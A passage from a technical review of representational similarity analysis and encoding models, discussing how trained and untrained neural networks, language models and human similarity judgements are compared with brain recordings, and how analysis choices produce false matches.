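where s is the correct architecture's score and s̄ the average score of the others. If the correct architecture scored 0.9 and the others averaged 0.8, the index would be only 0.06.

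These conditions favoured the method because the activity contained no noise and the right answer was among the candidates, which is unlikely in a study of the brain. But networks trained to sort the same images into the same categories may respond in similar ways despite their different wiring, so a high score for the wrong architecture can still correctly indicate similar responses.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar failure with a simulated zebrafish, in which a known circuit carries signals from the retina to the neurons that drive movement. A search guided by a language model found models that predicted activity on the test set as well as the best existing ones, but these new models failed on different kinds of stimuli because they relied on statistical shortcuts. When the researchers gave the search information about the circuit's structure,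 it recovered the mechanism. So a held-out test is weak if the held-out stimuli resemble those used for fitting.

### High RSA scores between different computations

Although RSA fits no weights, the choice of stimuli can still lead it to false matches. In *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024) showed that it is easy to get high RSA scores between two systems that classify objects in different ways. They wanted to explain why deep neural networks can score highly against the visual cortex but fail to account for most reported vision experiments in psychology.

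Suppose four objects have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and brightnesses of 4, 3, 2 and 1. One system responds only to length and the other only to brightness. Any two objects differ by the same amount in length as in brightness, so the two systems' dissimilarity matrices are identical and the RSA correlation is 1. If the researcher changes the brightnesses to 2, 4, 1 and 3, the correlation falls to −0.8, although neither system has changed.

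Dujmović and colleagues therefore ask researchers to manipulate images for theoretical reasons, instead of relying on whatever images they have. In a longer paper, *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, they link the problem to contradictory findings about how closely deep networks resemble primate vision. The size of the problem in a given study depends on how strongly the relevant features correlate in its images, so simulations alone cannot establish how large it is.

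Network training is another source of false matches. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on rows of 32 inputs, each either on or off. The networks had to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard feature, whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. They learned to output both perfectly, even for rows they had not seen. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Biases*, report that the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard feature only about 5 per cent.

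Suppose the activity contains only the two features, and the easy one has ten times as much variance as the hard one. Each stimulus then belongs to one of four groups, depending on which features are present. If groups that differ only in the hard feature are a distance of 1 apart, groups that differ only in the easy feature are 3.16 apart, and groups that differ in both are 3.32 apart. The RSA correlation is 0.998 with a network that represents only the easy feature and −0.45 with one that represents only the hard feature. If the two features had equal variance, both correlations would be 0.5.

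Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that computed both features closely resembled those that computed only the easy one. Among networks trained on pairs of features, two that computed only hard features could resemble each other less than either resembled a network that computed only easy ones. The low-variance activity still mattered for the output. When the researchers shifted activity along the hard feature's direction, the network's answers about that feature flipped, while its answers about the easy feature stayed the same unless the shift was extremely large.

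Two causes explained most of the difference in variance. Networks learn the easy feature first, and there are several ways to compute the hard one, each with its own pattern of activity. When the researchers trained networks on the hard feature first and counted the variance from every combination of its four inputs, the difference disappeared. The easy feature also comes partly from the input, since a linear probe could decode it from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

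Not all networks are biased towards easy features. ResNets trained to classify the colour, texture and shape of single objects gave more variance to shape, although they learned it last. Nobody knows whether brains favour simple features as much as networks with this bias do. Lampinen and colleagues note that brains probably learn by other rules and need to save energy. If brains have the same bias, a model could explain most of the variance in a recording without capturing the more complex computations.

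*Representation Biases* also gives the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do the same calculation on encrypted numbers as on plain ones, without decrypting them. Although this method is too slow for many practical uses, it shows that a system can compute with information that no simple comparison would find, because the encryption is designed to hide it. Another critique, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, reports that small, unrepresentative groups of neurons can produce similar decoding results, and that standard similarity scores hardly change even when the way the neurons as a whole encode the stimuli changes fundamentally.

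### Equivalent codes with different distances

The network with two features and the one with only the hard feature share a computation, so their correlation of −0.45 is a false mismatch. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) found false mismatches between systems that are far more alike. Their stimuli lie on a ring, as orientations and hues do. In an example with hues, four neurons prefer angles 90 degrees apart, and each responds with the cosine of the difference between the stimulus and its preferred angle, or with zero if the cosine is negative. All four preferred angles can be rotated together by any offset φ. Subtracting the responses of neurons with opposite preferences gives the cosine and sine of the stimulus angle, measured from φ, so a linear probe can recover the stimulus perfectly at any offset.

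However, the distances between responses depend on the offset. For example, red could be at 0 degrees, yellow at 90, green at 180 and blue at 270. With φ = 0, each hue activates one neuron and all six distances are 1.41, so the four hues have no similarity structure, as with the single-hue units. With φ = 45 degrees, each hue activates two neurons and shares one of them with each neighbouring hue. Neighbouring hues are 1 apart and opposite hues are 1.41 apart, which matches the hue circle exactly.

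A larger set of stimuli reduces the problem. With eight evenly spaced hues, the correlation with the hue circle is 0.91 for both offsets. But the two systems' distances correlate only 0.71 with each other, even though the systems differ only in rotation. A researcher who compared two people with such codes might conclude that they represent hue differently.

The effect also shrinks as the number of neurons grows. If each neuron responds to half the ring and the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, rotating the offset changes the normalised similarity of two stimuli by at most

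(2/n) tan(π/n)

This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for sixteen, so it would be negligible for a large population of broadly tuned neurons. But it can remain substantial when each neuron responds to only a narrow part of the ring. Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In one simulation, continued training aligned 15 neurons along four directions, and in another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

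Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. The CKA between two networks fell steadily as the difference between their offsets grew (r = −0.91), but a network's offset had no clear relation to how well it reproduced the images (r = 0.03). Their proof of equivalence covers only tasks in which all angles matter equally. If vertical and horizontal lines matter more than other lines, the offset matters too. Colour may not meet this condition either, since people may not treat all hues alike.

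### When RSA tracks what a network does

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out when RSA can be trusted for a simple kind of network, which multiplies its input x by one table of weights and the result by another:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The activity of the hidden layer, between the two tables, is W₁x. Multiplying this activity by any invertible table Q leaves the output unchanged if W₂Q⁻¹ replaces W₂. Gardner and Liu found the same freedom in the inverted encoding model, which is an analysis method, whereas here the freedom is in the system being analyzed.

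Three networks that compute the same function illustrate how much hidden layers can vary. Each network has a separate input line for red, yellow, green and blue, and outputs the hue's two coordinates on a circle of radius 1. The first network has one hidden unit for each hue. The second has two hidden units for the coordinates and a third unit that has no effect on the output and responds with +1 to red and green and −1 to yellow and blue. The third network has only the two coordinate units, scaled to keep the weights as small as possible.

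| Hidden layer | Distance between neighbouring hues | Distance between opposite hues | Correlation with the hue circle | Squared hidden activity plus squared output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per hue | 1.41 | 1.41 | undefined | 8.0 |
| Circle and extra unit | 2.45 | 2.00 | −1 | 10.0 |
| Smallest weights | 1.19 | 1.68 | 1 | 5.7 |

Braun and colleagues divide the solutions to a task into four types. The first includes every network that solves the task on the training data, and the second includes only those whose overall input–output function is also as small as possible. Both types allow almost any similarity structure in the hidden layer. To show this, they gave a network a task about items in a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activity in the shape of an elephant. Solutions of the third type minimise the hidden activity and output weights together,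 and those of the fourth minimise both weight matrices together. Each of these two types allows only one similarity structure, which the training data determine.

The researchers then let networks wander at random among solutions of each type and compared their hidden layers. When one network had a type of solution that allows arbitrary structure, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks with the same function. Scores were stable when both networks had minimal solutions, but networks that minimised different quantities did not match perfectly even when their functions were the same. Linear regression was also misleading, since its scores depended mainly on the type of solution and only slightly on whether the functions agreed. This happened because hidden layers with extra activity can predict many others.

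RSA therefore tracks function in these networks only if something pushes them towards a minimal solution. Noise in the weights can do this. Errors in W₁ grow when they pass through large output weights, and errors in W₂ grow when they multiply large hidden activity. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is proportional to the quantity in the last column of the table, so the network with the hue circle in its hidden layer is the most robust. Good performance on new data doesn't push networks towards a minimal solution. Neither does robustness to input noise, because that noise passes through the whole function and has the same effect however the hidden layer is arranged.

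The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its hidden activity until the responses to 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any image in the training set. They also expanded trained networks without changing their outputs, for example by rescaling units or adding ones that had no effect on the output. These networks generally lost accuracy faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights, as the linear theory would suggest.

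Real synapses fluctuate, so brains may be under similar pressure to find robust solutions. But Braun and colleagues proved their results for two-layer linear networks. Nobody has measured how strong this pressure is in a brain area or whether it leads to one similarity structure. Processing in the brain also unfolds over time. *Challenges for using Representational Similarity Analysis to Infer Cognitive Processes* compares three toy models of word reading and argues that what RSA can reveal about cognitive processes depends on assumptions about how they unfold.

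RSA has passed some tests on simulated data too. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* reports that its methods for comparing models gave conclusions that generalised correctly to new subjects and stimuli, both in simulations with deep networks and on resampled brain recordings. This is important for deciding whether a measured similarity structure is reliable, but a reliable structure can still be misleading about function, as with the hidden layer with the elephants, which would produce the same distances every time.

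These small networks show that systems can score high without sharing a computation, or low despite sharing one. Judging from a score whether a computation is shared therefore requires further evidence, such as stimuli that separate the features in question or interventions that show which activity the system uses. The networks cannot show how often brain studies go wrong, since their designers often chose them to make the problem visible.

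## Brain recordings compared with trained and untrained networks

The right answer is unknown for a real brain area, so researchers need another way to judge how much a high score means. One way is to score each artificial network twice, once after training and once with random weights. Both versions have the same architecture and receive the same images or sentences. The untrained network's score can come only from the architecture, the stimuli and the comparison method, so the difference between the two scores measures what learning contributed. Untrained networks often score well, and in some studies they have outscored trained ones.

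### Nine architectures and the inferior temporal cortex

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine image-recognition networks with brain scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 colour pictures of faces, objects and places. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. For each person, the researchers computed a dissimilarity matrix for the inferior temporal cortex, covering 1,891 pairs of pictures.

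The networks had between 8 and 201 layers and between 1.2 million and 138 million weights. Their developers had trained all of them to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. To make the untrained versions, Storrs and colleagues replaced the weights in each layer with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained ones. The untrained versions therefore retained one effect of training, the scale of the weights in each layer.

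The fitting had two steps. First, for each layer, the researchers found the 100 directions in its activity along which 3,020 other photographs varied most. They made a dissimilarity matrix for each direction and gave each matrix a non-negative weight, so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to the brain's matrix. This is feature reweighting, applied to directions in the activity instead of single units. Second, they weighted the layers in the same way. For the "unfitted" networks, they skipped the first step and used each layer's full activity, but still fitted one weight per layer. In every round, the researchers fitted the weights on some of the pictures and people, then scored the result on 12 other pictures and five other people.

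The table gives the average share of the explainable variance for the nine architectures. This share is the squared correlation as a fraction of what the noise ceiling allows. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given the measurement noise.

| | Unfitted | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Training the unfitted networks raised the explained share by 0.07 (57 per cent), and fitting the untrained ones raised it by 0.09 (73 per cent). Training and fitting together added 0.36. Fitting the trained networks raised the share by 124 per cent, from a starting share that Storrs and colleagues give as 0.21, not 0.19. The percentages look large because the starting shares are small.

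Fitting helped the untrained networks less than the trained ones, bringing them only to 0.21. If the mapping could produce the brain's structure from any rich activity, both would have gained equally, so the trained networks must contain features that the untrained ones lack. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training on object recognition develops roughly the right features but not in the proportions found in the brain, and that the fitted weights then correct the proportions.

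Nearly half of the 124 per cent rise in explained share that the study counts as fitting came without using any brain data. When the researchers kept the 100 directions but weighted them equally, the trained networks' correlation with the brain rose by 25.5 per cent. The explained share is the square of the correlation, so it rose by roughly 57 per cent. This part of the gain came from discarding directions along which natural photographs hardly vary. The rest came from weights that the researchers fitted to people's brain recordings.

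Fitting also removed most of the differences between architectures. Among unfitted trained networks, 8 of 36 pairs differed in score by more than the variation between people, but after fitting, none did. Before fitting, architectures that scored well untrained also tended to score well trained (a correlation of 0.49), which suggested that some architectures match the brain better than others. After fitting, this correlation was 0.07. Neither a network's depth nor its accuracy at recognising objects predicted its score.

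The nine networks may have learned the same features in different proportions, in which case the weights removed a superficial difference. But the test may also have been too coarse to separate them. With 62 pictures, the fitted networks reached a correlation of about 0.28 with an individual's matrix, and the ceiling was only about 0.40. Han and colleagues found that networks with different architectures got similar scores even when one of those networks had produced the activity. The equal scores are therefore weak evidence that the nine networks are equally good models of the brain.

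The researchers repeated the analysis for V1, whose similarity structure is very different from that of the inferior temporal cortex. Individual participants' V1 matrices had an average correlation of 0.38 with the group's V1 matrix but only 0.16 with the group's matrix for the inferior temporal cortex. The same nine networks also predicted V1 well when fitted to it. In the fitted networks, the best layers for V1 were on average 48 per cent of the way from input to output, and the best layers for the inferior temporal cortex were 70 per cent of the way. In the unfitted networks, the figures were 59 and 56 per cent. In these data, the often reported match between a network's successive layers and the successive stages of visual cortex appeared only after the researchers fitted weights within the layers.

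### A separate fit for every voxel

Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, allowed a much larger class of mappings. Classical RSA fits nothing, but they fitted an encoding model to each voxel and used these models to predict response patterns to new pictures. They then computed a dissimilarity matrix from the predicted patterns and correlated it with the measured one. Their method has a weight for every combination of network unit and voxel, whereas Storrs and colleagues had 100 weights per layer for the whole brain area.

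Konkle and Alvarez tested whether the visual system needs to learn categories. They trained one group of networks to recognise categories and another, without labels, to place different crops of the same photograph close together and away from other photographs. They then used each picture's nearest neighbours in a network's activity to assign it to one of 1,000 categories. The assigned category was correct 59 per cent of the time for the category-trained network and 37 per cent for the networks trained without labels. Yet in 56 of 60 comparisons with the brain, the networks trained without labels scored higher than the category-trained ones or did not differ significantly from them.

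Untrained networks with the same architecture named only 3.5 per cent of the pictures correctly, but they were competitive with the trained ones at matching recordings from the early visual areas, and partly competitive in the next region. In the most forward region, where responses depend more on the kind of object pictured, both kinds of trained network were clearly better.

Konkle and Alvarez examined why the untrained networks did so well in the early areas. These networks predicted distances between pictures that were close to zero, but the tiny differences among those distances agreed with the brain, and the voxel fits amplified them. Because a correlation ignores scale, they could score as highly as large differences. The fitted score therefore indicates whether a structure is present anywhere in a network's activity, however faintly, while the unfitted score depends on whether that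 structure dominates the activity. The two scores can disagree completely, as they did in the hidden layer that combined a hue circle with an extra unit.

Small choices in the architecture also mattered. The networks used group normalisation, which rescales groups of units separately for each picture. When Konkle and Alvarez used other kinds of normalisation, the untrained networks generally fitted the brain less well, particularly in the early areas. An untrained network is therefore not a neutral baseline. Engineers chose its design because it helps networks learn to recognise objects, and some of that design improves the fit to the brain even before training.

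The choice of pictures had an even larger effect. One set showed eight objects, some animate, at five orientations each. The networks trained without labels explained 94 per cent of the explainable variance in the most forward region for this set, but only 32 per cent for a set of 72 inanimate objects. The first set probably let the networks score well by separating a few very different items, while the second required finer distinctions. A researcher who used only the first set might have concluded that the networks had almost fully captured human object representation.

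### The untrained network that won at V1

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported in April that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one, in a comparison that used no fitted weights. Leutenegger trained a small convolutional network to sort photographs 32 pixels wide into ten categories, and it reached 75 per cent accuracy. The untrained version scored 10 per cent, or chance. Leutenegger then gave both networks 720 photographs of objects, resized to 224 pixels, and used RSA to compare their first layers with V1 in three people. In the preprint's revised version, the untrained network's correlation was 0.053 and the trained network's was 0.022.

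Truzzi and Cusack (2020) and Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, had already reported that untrained convolutional networks could rival or beat trained ones as models of visual cortex. If so, the wiring of the early visual system might supply most of its similarity structure before any learning.

The revised preprint also gives reasons for caution, two of them from a follow-up study. The untrained network's advantage vanished when Leutenegger showed the networks pictures at their training resolution of 32 pixels. In the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to objects, the trained network was slightly ahead (0.008 against −0.003). The untrained network did reach the lower estimate of the noise ceiling for V1 (0.051), but each picture's average brightness alone reached 0.054. Any model that reflected brightness could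 therefore appear to explain V1 fully in these data.

In November, Leutenegger (2026, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*) traced the result to how the April analysis had rescaled the voxels. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every picture, which gives all the responses a common profile. The April analysis had rescaled each voxel over all the trials in the experiment. But the 720 pictures all came from a single scanning session, in which the voxels' average responses differed from their averages over the whole experiment. A profile common to all 720 responses therefore remained after the rescaling.

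A common profile affects RSA when the distance between two patterns is one minus their correlation. Suppose each picture evokes the same profile, with strength 3 if the picture has high contrast and 2 if it has low contrast. Each picture also evokes a pattern of its own, with strength 1, which has nothing in common with the profile or with the other pictures' patterns. Two high-contrast pictures then have a correlation of

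(3 × 3)/(3² + 1²) = 0.90

Two high-contrast pictures have a correlation of 0.90, two low-contrast pictures have 0.80, and one of each has 0.85. The distances are therefore 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, and they depend only on contrast, not on what the pictures show. If a network also has a common profile that grows stronger with contrast, its distances will have the same order.

Leutenegger tested this explanation on a second set of recordings, the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people saw the same 515 photographs three times each over many sessions. Before loading the raw responses, Leutenegger predicted in writing that the untrained network would have a higher RSA score than the trained network if the common profile stayed in the data. The untrained network scored higher in all eight people. The table gives the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained network's.

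| Treatment of the voxels | 720 object pictures, three people | Natural Scenes Dataset, eight people |
|---|---|---|
| Raw responses | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Rescaled over all trials | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Rescaled within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

Rescaling over all trials was enough in the second dataset because its picture presentations were spread over 30 sessions, so they did not all share one session's profile.

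The untrained network's distances depended more on response strength than the trained network's did, but it was no better at predicting how strongly each picture would drive V1. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the untrained network's dissimilarity matrix correlated 0.56 with a matrix built only from the strength of its responses, compared with 0.21 for the trained network. The brain's matrix correlated 0.88 with its own strength matrix when the profile was left in and 0.07 when Leutenegger rescaled within sessions. After Leutenegger removed the response-strength structure from both the brain and the networks, the untrained network went from 0.116 ahead of the trained one to 0.009 behind it.

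Encoding models avoid the problem because they fit a constant for each voxel, which absorbs the common profile. With ridge regression, the trained network did better than the untrained one in both datasets, and in all eight people in the second. Leutenegger also ran 28 distinct versions of the RSA comparison on the object pictures, varying the distance measure and the scaling of units and voxels. Five favoured the untrained network, nine favoured the trained one, and 14 did not distinguish between them. In the Natural Scenes Dataset with its standard scaling, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network.

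These results explain Leutenegger's own earlier finding well, but they don't settle whether the same explanation applies to the other reports, whose data and methods the November paper did not re-analyse. The paper also doesn't explain why the untrained network kept a small lead (0.023) on the object pictures when the distance was Euclidean, which does not change when a common profile is subtracted. Of the 88 predictions Leutenegger wrote down in advance, 24 failed. Both networks reached only 10 to 15 per cent of the lower estimate of the noise ceiling in the Natural Scenes Dataset, so the dispute is about small differences between two models that leave most of V1's similarity structure unexplained.

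### Equal scores for different dimensions

A trained and an untrained network may predict different parts of the brain's activity even when they predict it equally well. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues developed a way to check this, using the same eight people and 515 photographs. They first identified the reproducible patterns of activity in each of seven areas of early and intermediate visual cortex per hemisphere. To do this, they split the repeated presentations into two halves, predicted the responses in one half from those in the other, and found the directions in voxel space that these predictions consistently recovered.

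They then predicted the same area from a network and asked whether the predictions contained each reproducible direction. If u is a direction of length 1, and P is the matrix that projects any pattern onto the space spanned by the predictions, the coverage of that direction is

uᵀPu

Coverage is 1 if the direction lies entirely inside the space, 0.25 if it is at 60 degrees to the space, and 0 if it is perpendicular. The researchers averaged coverage over the most reproducible directions, giving more weight to the more reproducible ones.

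The researchers compared trained and untrained versions of four architectures and picked out 29 pairs of one trained and one untrained network whose prediction accuracy differed by 0.01 or less. The average difference in accuracy was 0.002, but the trained networks' average coverage was higher by 0.149. To judge the size of this gap, the researchers also predicted each person's brain recordings from those of other people. Nine in ten pairs of equally accurate human predictors differed in coverage by less than 0.035. Of the 29 network pairs, 23 differed in coverage by more than 0.035, and the trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of those.

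Nakamura and colleagues warn that coverage shows whether a model's predictions vary along a direction, not how accurately they do so. Coverage also tends to be higher for models whose predictions span more directions, but the trained networks still had higher coverage when every model was given the same number of directions (two or three). The results suggest that untrained networks reach some of their scores while recovering fewer of the brain's reproducible dimensions than trained networks with the same scores. The method cannot show what the missing dimensions represent, and the study covers only areas up to the middle of the visual system.

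### Neighbouring sentences in language studies

Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT2-XL, appeared to explain all the explainable variance in one set. Untrained models also predicted the recordings well, and some researchers suggested that the transformer architecture makes computation more brain-like even before training.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They focused on a dataset in which people read passages of three or four sentences while a scanner recorded one fMRI image per sentence. Its two experiments had 384 and 243 sentences. Earlier studies had tested their encoding models on randomly chosen sentences. If a tenth of the sentences are held out this way, the chance that a held-out sentence from a four-sentence passage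 has at least one other sentence from that passage in the fitting data is over 99 per cent.

This is a problem because of temporal autocorrelation, meaning that measurements taken close together in time tend to be similar. A model can predict the response to a held-out sentence by copying the responses to the sentences before and after it, without using any information about language. To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with one feature per sentence. Each feature responds most to its own sentence, less to nearby sentences in the same passage, and not at all to other passages. These features are like the single-hue units with overlapping responses, but their neighbours are close in time instead of colour.

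A small example shows what such a model does. Suppose a passage has four sentences, and each feature responds at strength 1 to its own sentence and 0.4 to the sentences next to it. If the second sentence is held out, the smallest weights that fit the other three give the prediction

0.58y₁ + 0.78y₃ − 0.40y₄

where y₁, y₃ and y₄ are the voxel's responses to the other three sentences, measured from its average. The model has simply mixed the neighbouring responses. If the whole passage is held out, the weights for its four features stay at zero, and the model can do no better than predict the average.

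On randomly drawn test sentences, this model without any words in it predicted the brain better than GPT2-XL did. It accounted for 82 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 63 per cent in the second. GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted best on these sentences, but when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages instead, its middle layers did. Across layers, the scores on random sentences and on new passages had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments.

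Sentences in the same passage also share a topic, so neighbouring responses may resemble each other partly because of what the sentences mean. The result therefore does not show that 82 per cent of GPT2-XL's score was a scanner artefact, but it does show that testing on randomly chosen sentences cannot distinguish a model of language from a model of which sentences were next to each other.

With whole passages held out, the researchers turned to the untrained version of GPT2-XL. They measured each model by how much it reduced the prediction error on held-out data, compared with always predicting the average of the training data:

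R² = 1 − (error of the model)/(error of the average)

The researchers suspected that the untrained network carried each sentence's number of words and its position in the passage. Both can get into a network without any training. An early nonlinear step turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. When the researchers summed the activity over a sentence's words to get one pattern per sentence, this positive average made the total grow with the number of words. Position gets in because the architecture adds a fixed vector for each position in the text. Even when these vectors are random, sentences in the same place in their passages receive similar ones.

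A model with only these two facts, coded in five numbers, predicted brain responses better on average than any model that included the untrained network. Adding the network improved predictions in fewer than 2 per cent of the voxels, and none of these improvements remained significant after correction for the number of voxels. The researchers gave the small set of features its own ridge penalty, because a penalty shared with a network's many features tends to suppress a small set and might have hidden how much the two facts explained.

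The untrained transformer's success here can therefore be explained without assuming brain-like computation. The brain's response to longer sentences may be real, but a word count captures it as well as the untrained transformer does. Sentence length, sentence position and fixed vectors for individual words also accounted for most of the trained network's score, while information about word sense and sentence structure added a small amount. These results come from one dataset of short passages, where sentence length and position vary in a regular way, and contextual processing may contribute more in other recordings.

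### Stricter controls for language models

Jia (2026), in the preprint *Do Language Models Align with Brains? Prediction Scores Are Not Enough*, went further by requiring every language-model score to beat the best of several controls. Jia used data derived from three sets of recordings of people following natural language. The controls included random features with the same number of dimensions, random features with the same autocorrelation, model features shifted in time, features computed from reversed text, and features with their layer labels shuffled. To count as aligned, a model also had to match the pattern of scores obtained when one person's brain data are used to predict another's, lose accuracy in the right places when Jia removed a particular feature, and come near the reliability of the brain data.

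No model passed the tests. A looser analysis would have produced many positive results, since 196 of the 414 prediction scores improved on a simple baseline and 1,224 of the 2,304 comparisons of score patterns were positive. But in each case a control did at least as well, and Jia classed all 146 final results as explained by the controls. To show that the tests could be passed, Jia also ran them on recordings and signals with known structure. Repeated recordings from one dataset passed the test of score patterns, and a simulated signal passed all the tests.

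Jia's result is weaker evidence against language models than it first appears. Only 35 of the 414 prediction scores were positive correlations, so in most comparisons the encoding models failed to predict the brain at all. Such a model will lose to its controls whether or not its features resemble the brain's. Of the 414 scores, 378 came from a single dataset. Comparing against the best of many controls also makes the test stricter. If eight controls scored at chance independently, the best would on average lie about 1.4 standard deviations above their mean, so a modest true effect could easily fall below it. Some of the controls also contain a lot of language information. Features with shuffled layer labels still come from a language model, so losing to them shows that the choice of layer doesn't matter, but the model could still have something in common with the brain.

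The preprint's more useful contribution is its standard of comparison. Feghhi and colleagues showed that one well-chosen simple model can account for an impressive score. Jia requires such controls routinely, and also requires the tests to detect a known effect before anyone interprets a failure. The second requirement is as important as the first, because a test that rejects everything is uninformative.

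### Why untrained networks score well

An untrained network may match the brain because the measure is too lenient, in which case researchers could learn little about either from the match. It may also match because the architecture and the input supply much of the structure, in which case the brain could have that structure without much learning. A lenient measure should give untrained networks high scores in every brain area and against any target. Structure inherited from the input should improve the match most in areas whose responses stay close to the input, and simple descriptions of the input should do about as well as the network.

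In vision, the evidence mostly fits inheritance. Konkle and Alvarez found that untrained networks matched early visual areas about as well as trained networks did, but matched areas further forward less well, even though the same flexible mapping was available for every area. Storrs and colleagues found that fitting could not make up for missing features in the inferior temporal cortex. The derivation in the mathematics section suggests this pattern, because random weights roughly preserve the distances between images.

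The convolutional architecture extracts something useful from images even without training, but simple measurements of light predicted the brain recordings better. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, Leutenegger's encoding models for V1 reached a median correlation of 0.342 with the untrained network, 0.395 with the trained one, and 0.417 with just two maps, one of brightness and one of local contrast. On the object pictures, the untrained network scored about 0.04. Raw pixels and a bank of filters for oriented edges scored at most 0.02, while the two maps scored more than twice as high as the untrained network.

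Leniency was the larger factor in the language studies and in the April result for V1. Random test sentences raised the score of a model that contained no words, and a common profile in the voxels raised the score of a network whose distances depended on response strength. In both cases, the score changed sharply when the researchers corrected one step in the analysis and kept the same network and recordings.

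How much of a match researchers attribute to architecture also depends on the mapping. In Storrs and colleagues' results, untrained networks explained 63 per cent as much as trained networks without fitting and 44 per cent as much with it. Neither figure is the true contribution of architecture, because a flexible mapping can recover faint features, while an unfitted comparison counts only those that dominate the activity. A study that reports only one of these figures can make learning look more or less important than it would with a different mapping.

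If V1 and an untrained network both place high-contrast pictures close together, V1 still has that similarity structure, but the match does not show that the two systems learned to see in the same way. A trained network's match supports a claim about learning only to the extent that it exceeds the untrained network's match, under the same mapping and on the same held-out stimuli. To support a claim that goes beyond simple properties of the stimuli, it must also exceed the match obtained from those properties alone, such as brightness and contrast for pictures, or length and position for sentences.

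## Networks compared with human similarity judgements

Researchers can also compare a network directly with people's similarity judgements, without using neural data. The target is the similarity structure itself, and an online experiment can collect millions of judgements. Many of these studies still fit a mapping before scoring the network, so the match may again come partly from the fitting.

### Ratings and odd-one-out choices

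Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, showed people two photographs at a time and asked them to rate their similarity from 0 to 10. They used six sets of 120 photographs: animals, cars, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Ten people rated each of the 7,140 pairs in each set. The average ratings directly give a similarity matrix, as they did for Ekman's colours. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures, and people may use the rating scale differently.

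The odd-one-out task needs no scale. A person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Hebart and colleagues collected such choices for 1,854 objects from an image collection called THINGS, and the full set now has 4.7 million choices from more than 12,000 people. That is less than half a per cent of the billion or so possible triplets, and each pair of objects appears in only about eight of the judged ones. Researchers therefore have to infer the similarity structure from a model of how people choose. If S is the similarity of two objects, the usual model gives the probability that c is the odd one out among a, b and c as

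p(c) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

If a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 to a candelabra, people should pick the candelabra as the odd one out 79 per cent of the time. The VICE method gives each object a position on a few dozen dimensions and adjusts the positions to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

People often disagree about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports that when 25 people judged each of 1,000 triplets, the best possible predictor would have been right 67.2 per cent of the time. Guessing gives 33.3 per cent, so useful scores lie between these two. VICE reaches about 64 per cent but cannot predict choices about objects it was not fitted on. Random triplets mostly contain unrelated objects,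 so choices depend much more on broad categories than on fine differences, such as those between two breeds of dog.

Researchers can give a network the same test by finding the two pictures that produce the most similar activity in it and counting the third as its choice. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used the same technique to derive dimensions from a network's choices and from people's.

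### One weight per feature

Peterson and colleagues first compared the ratings with networks as they were, then fitted one weight per feature. The predicted similarity of pictures i and j was

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖfᵢₖfⱼₖ

where fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for picture i. This is feature reweighting, except that weights could be negative. The best network, VGG, supplied 4,096 features, so there were 4,096 weights for 7,140 averaged ratings. With that many weights and no penalty, meaningless features would explain about 57 per cent of the variance in the ratings used to fit them. The researchers added a ridge penalty and scored the weights on ratings left out of the fit.

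The table gives the share of variance explained. The "new pairs" scores are for held-out pairs of pictures, and the "new pictures" scores are for held-out pictures.

| | Animals | Cars | Fruits | Furniture | Mixed | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Fitted, new pairs | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Fitted, new pictures | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
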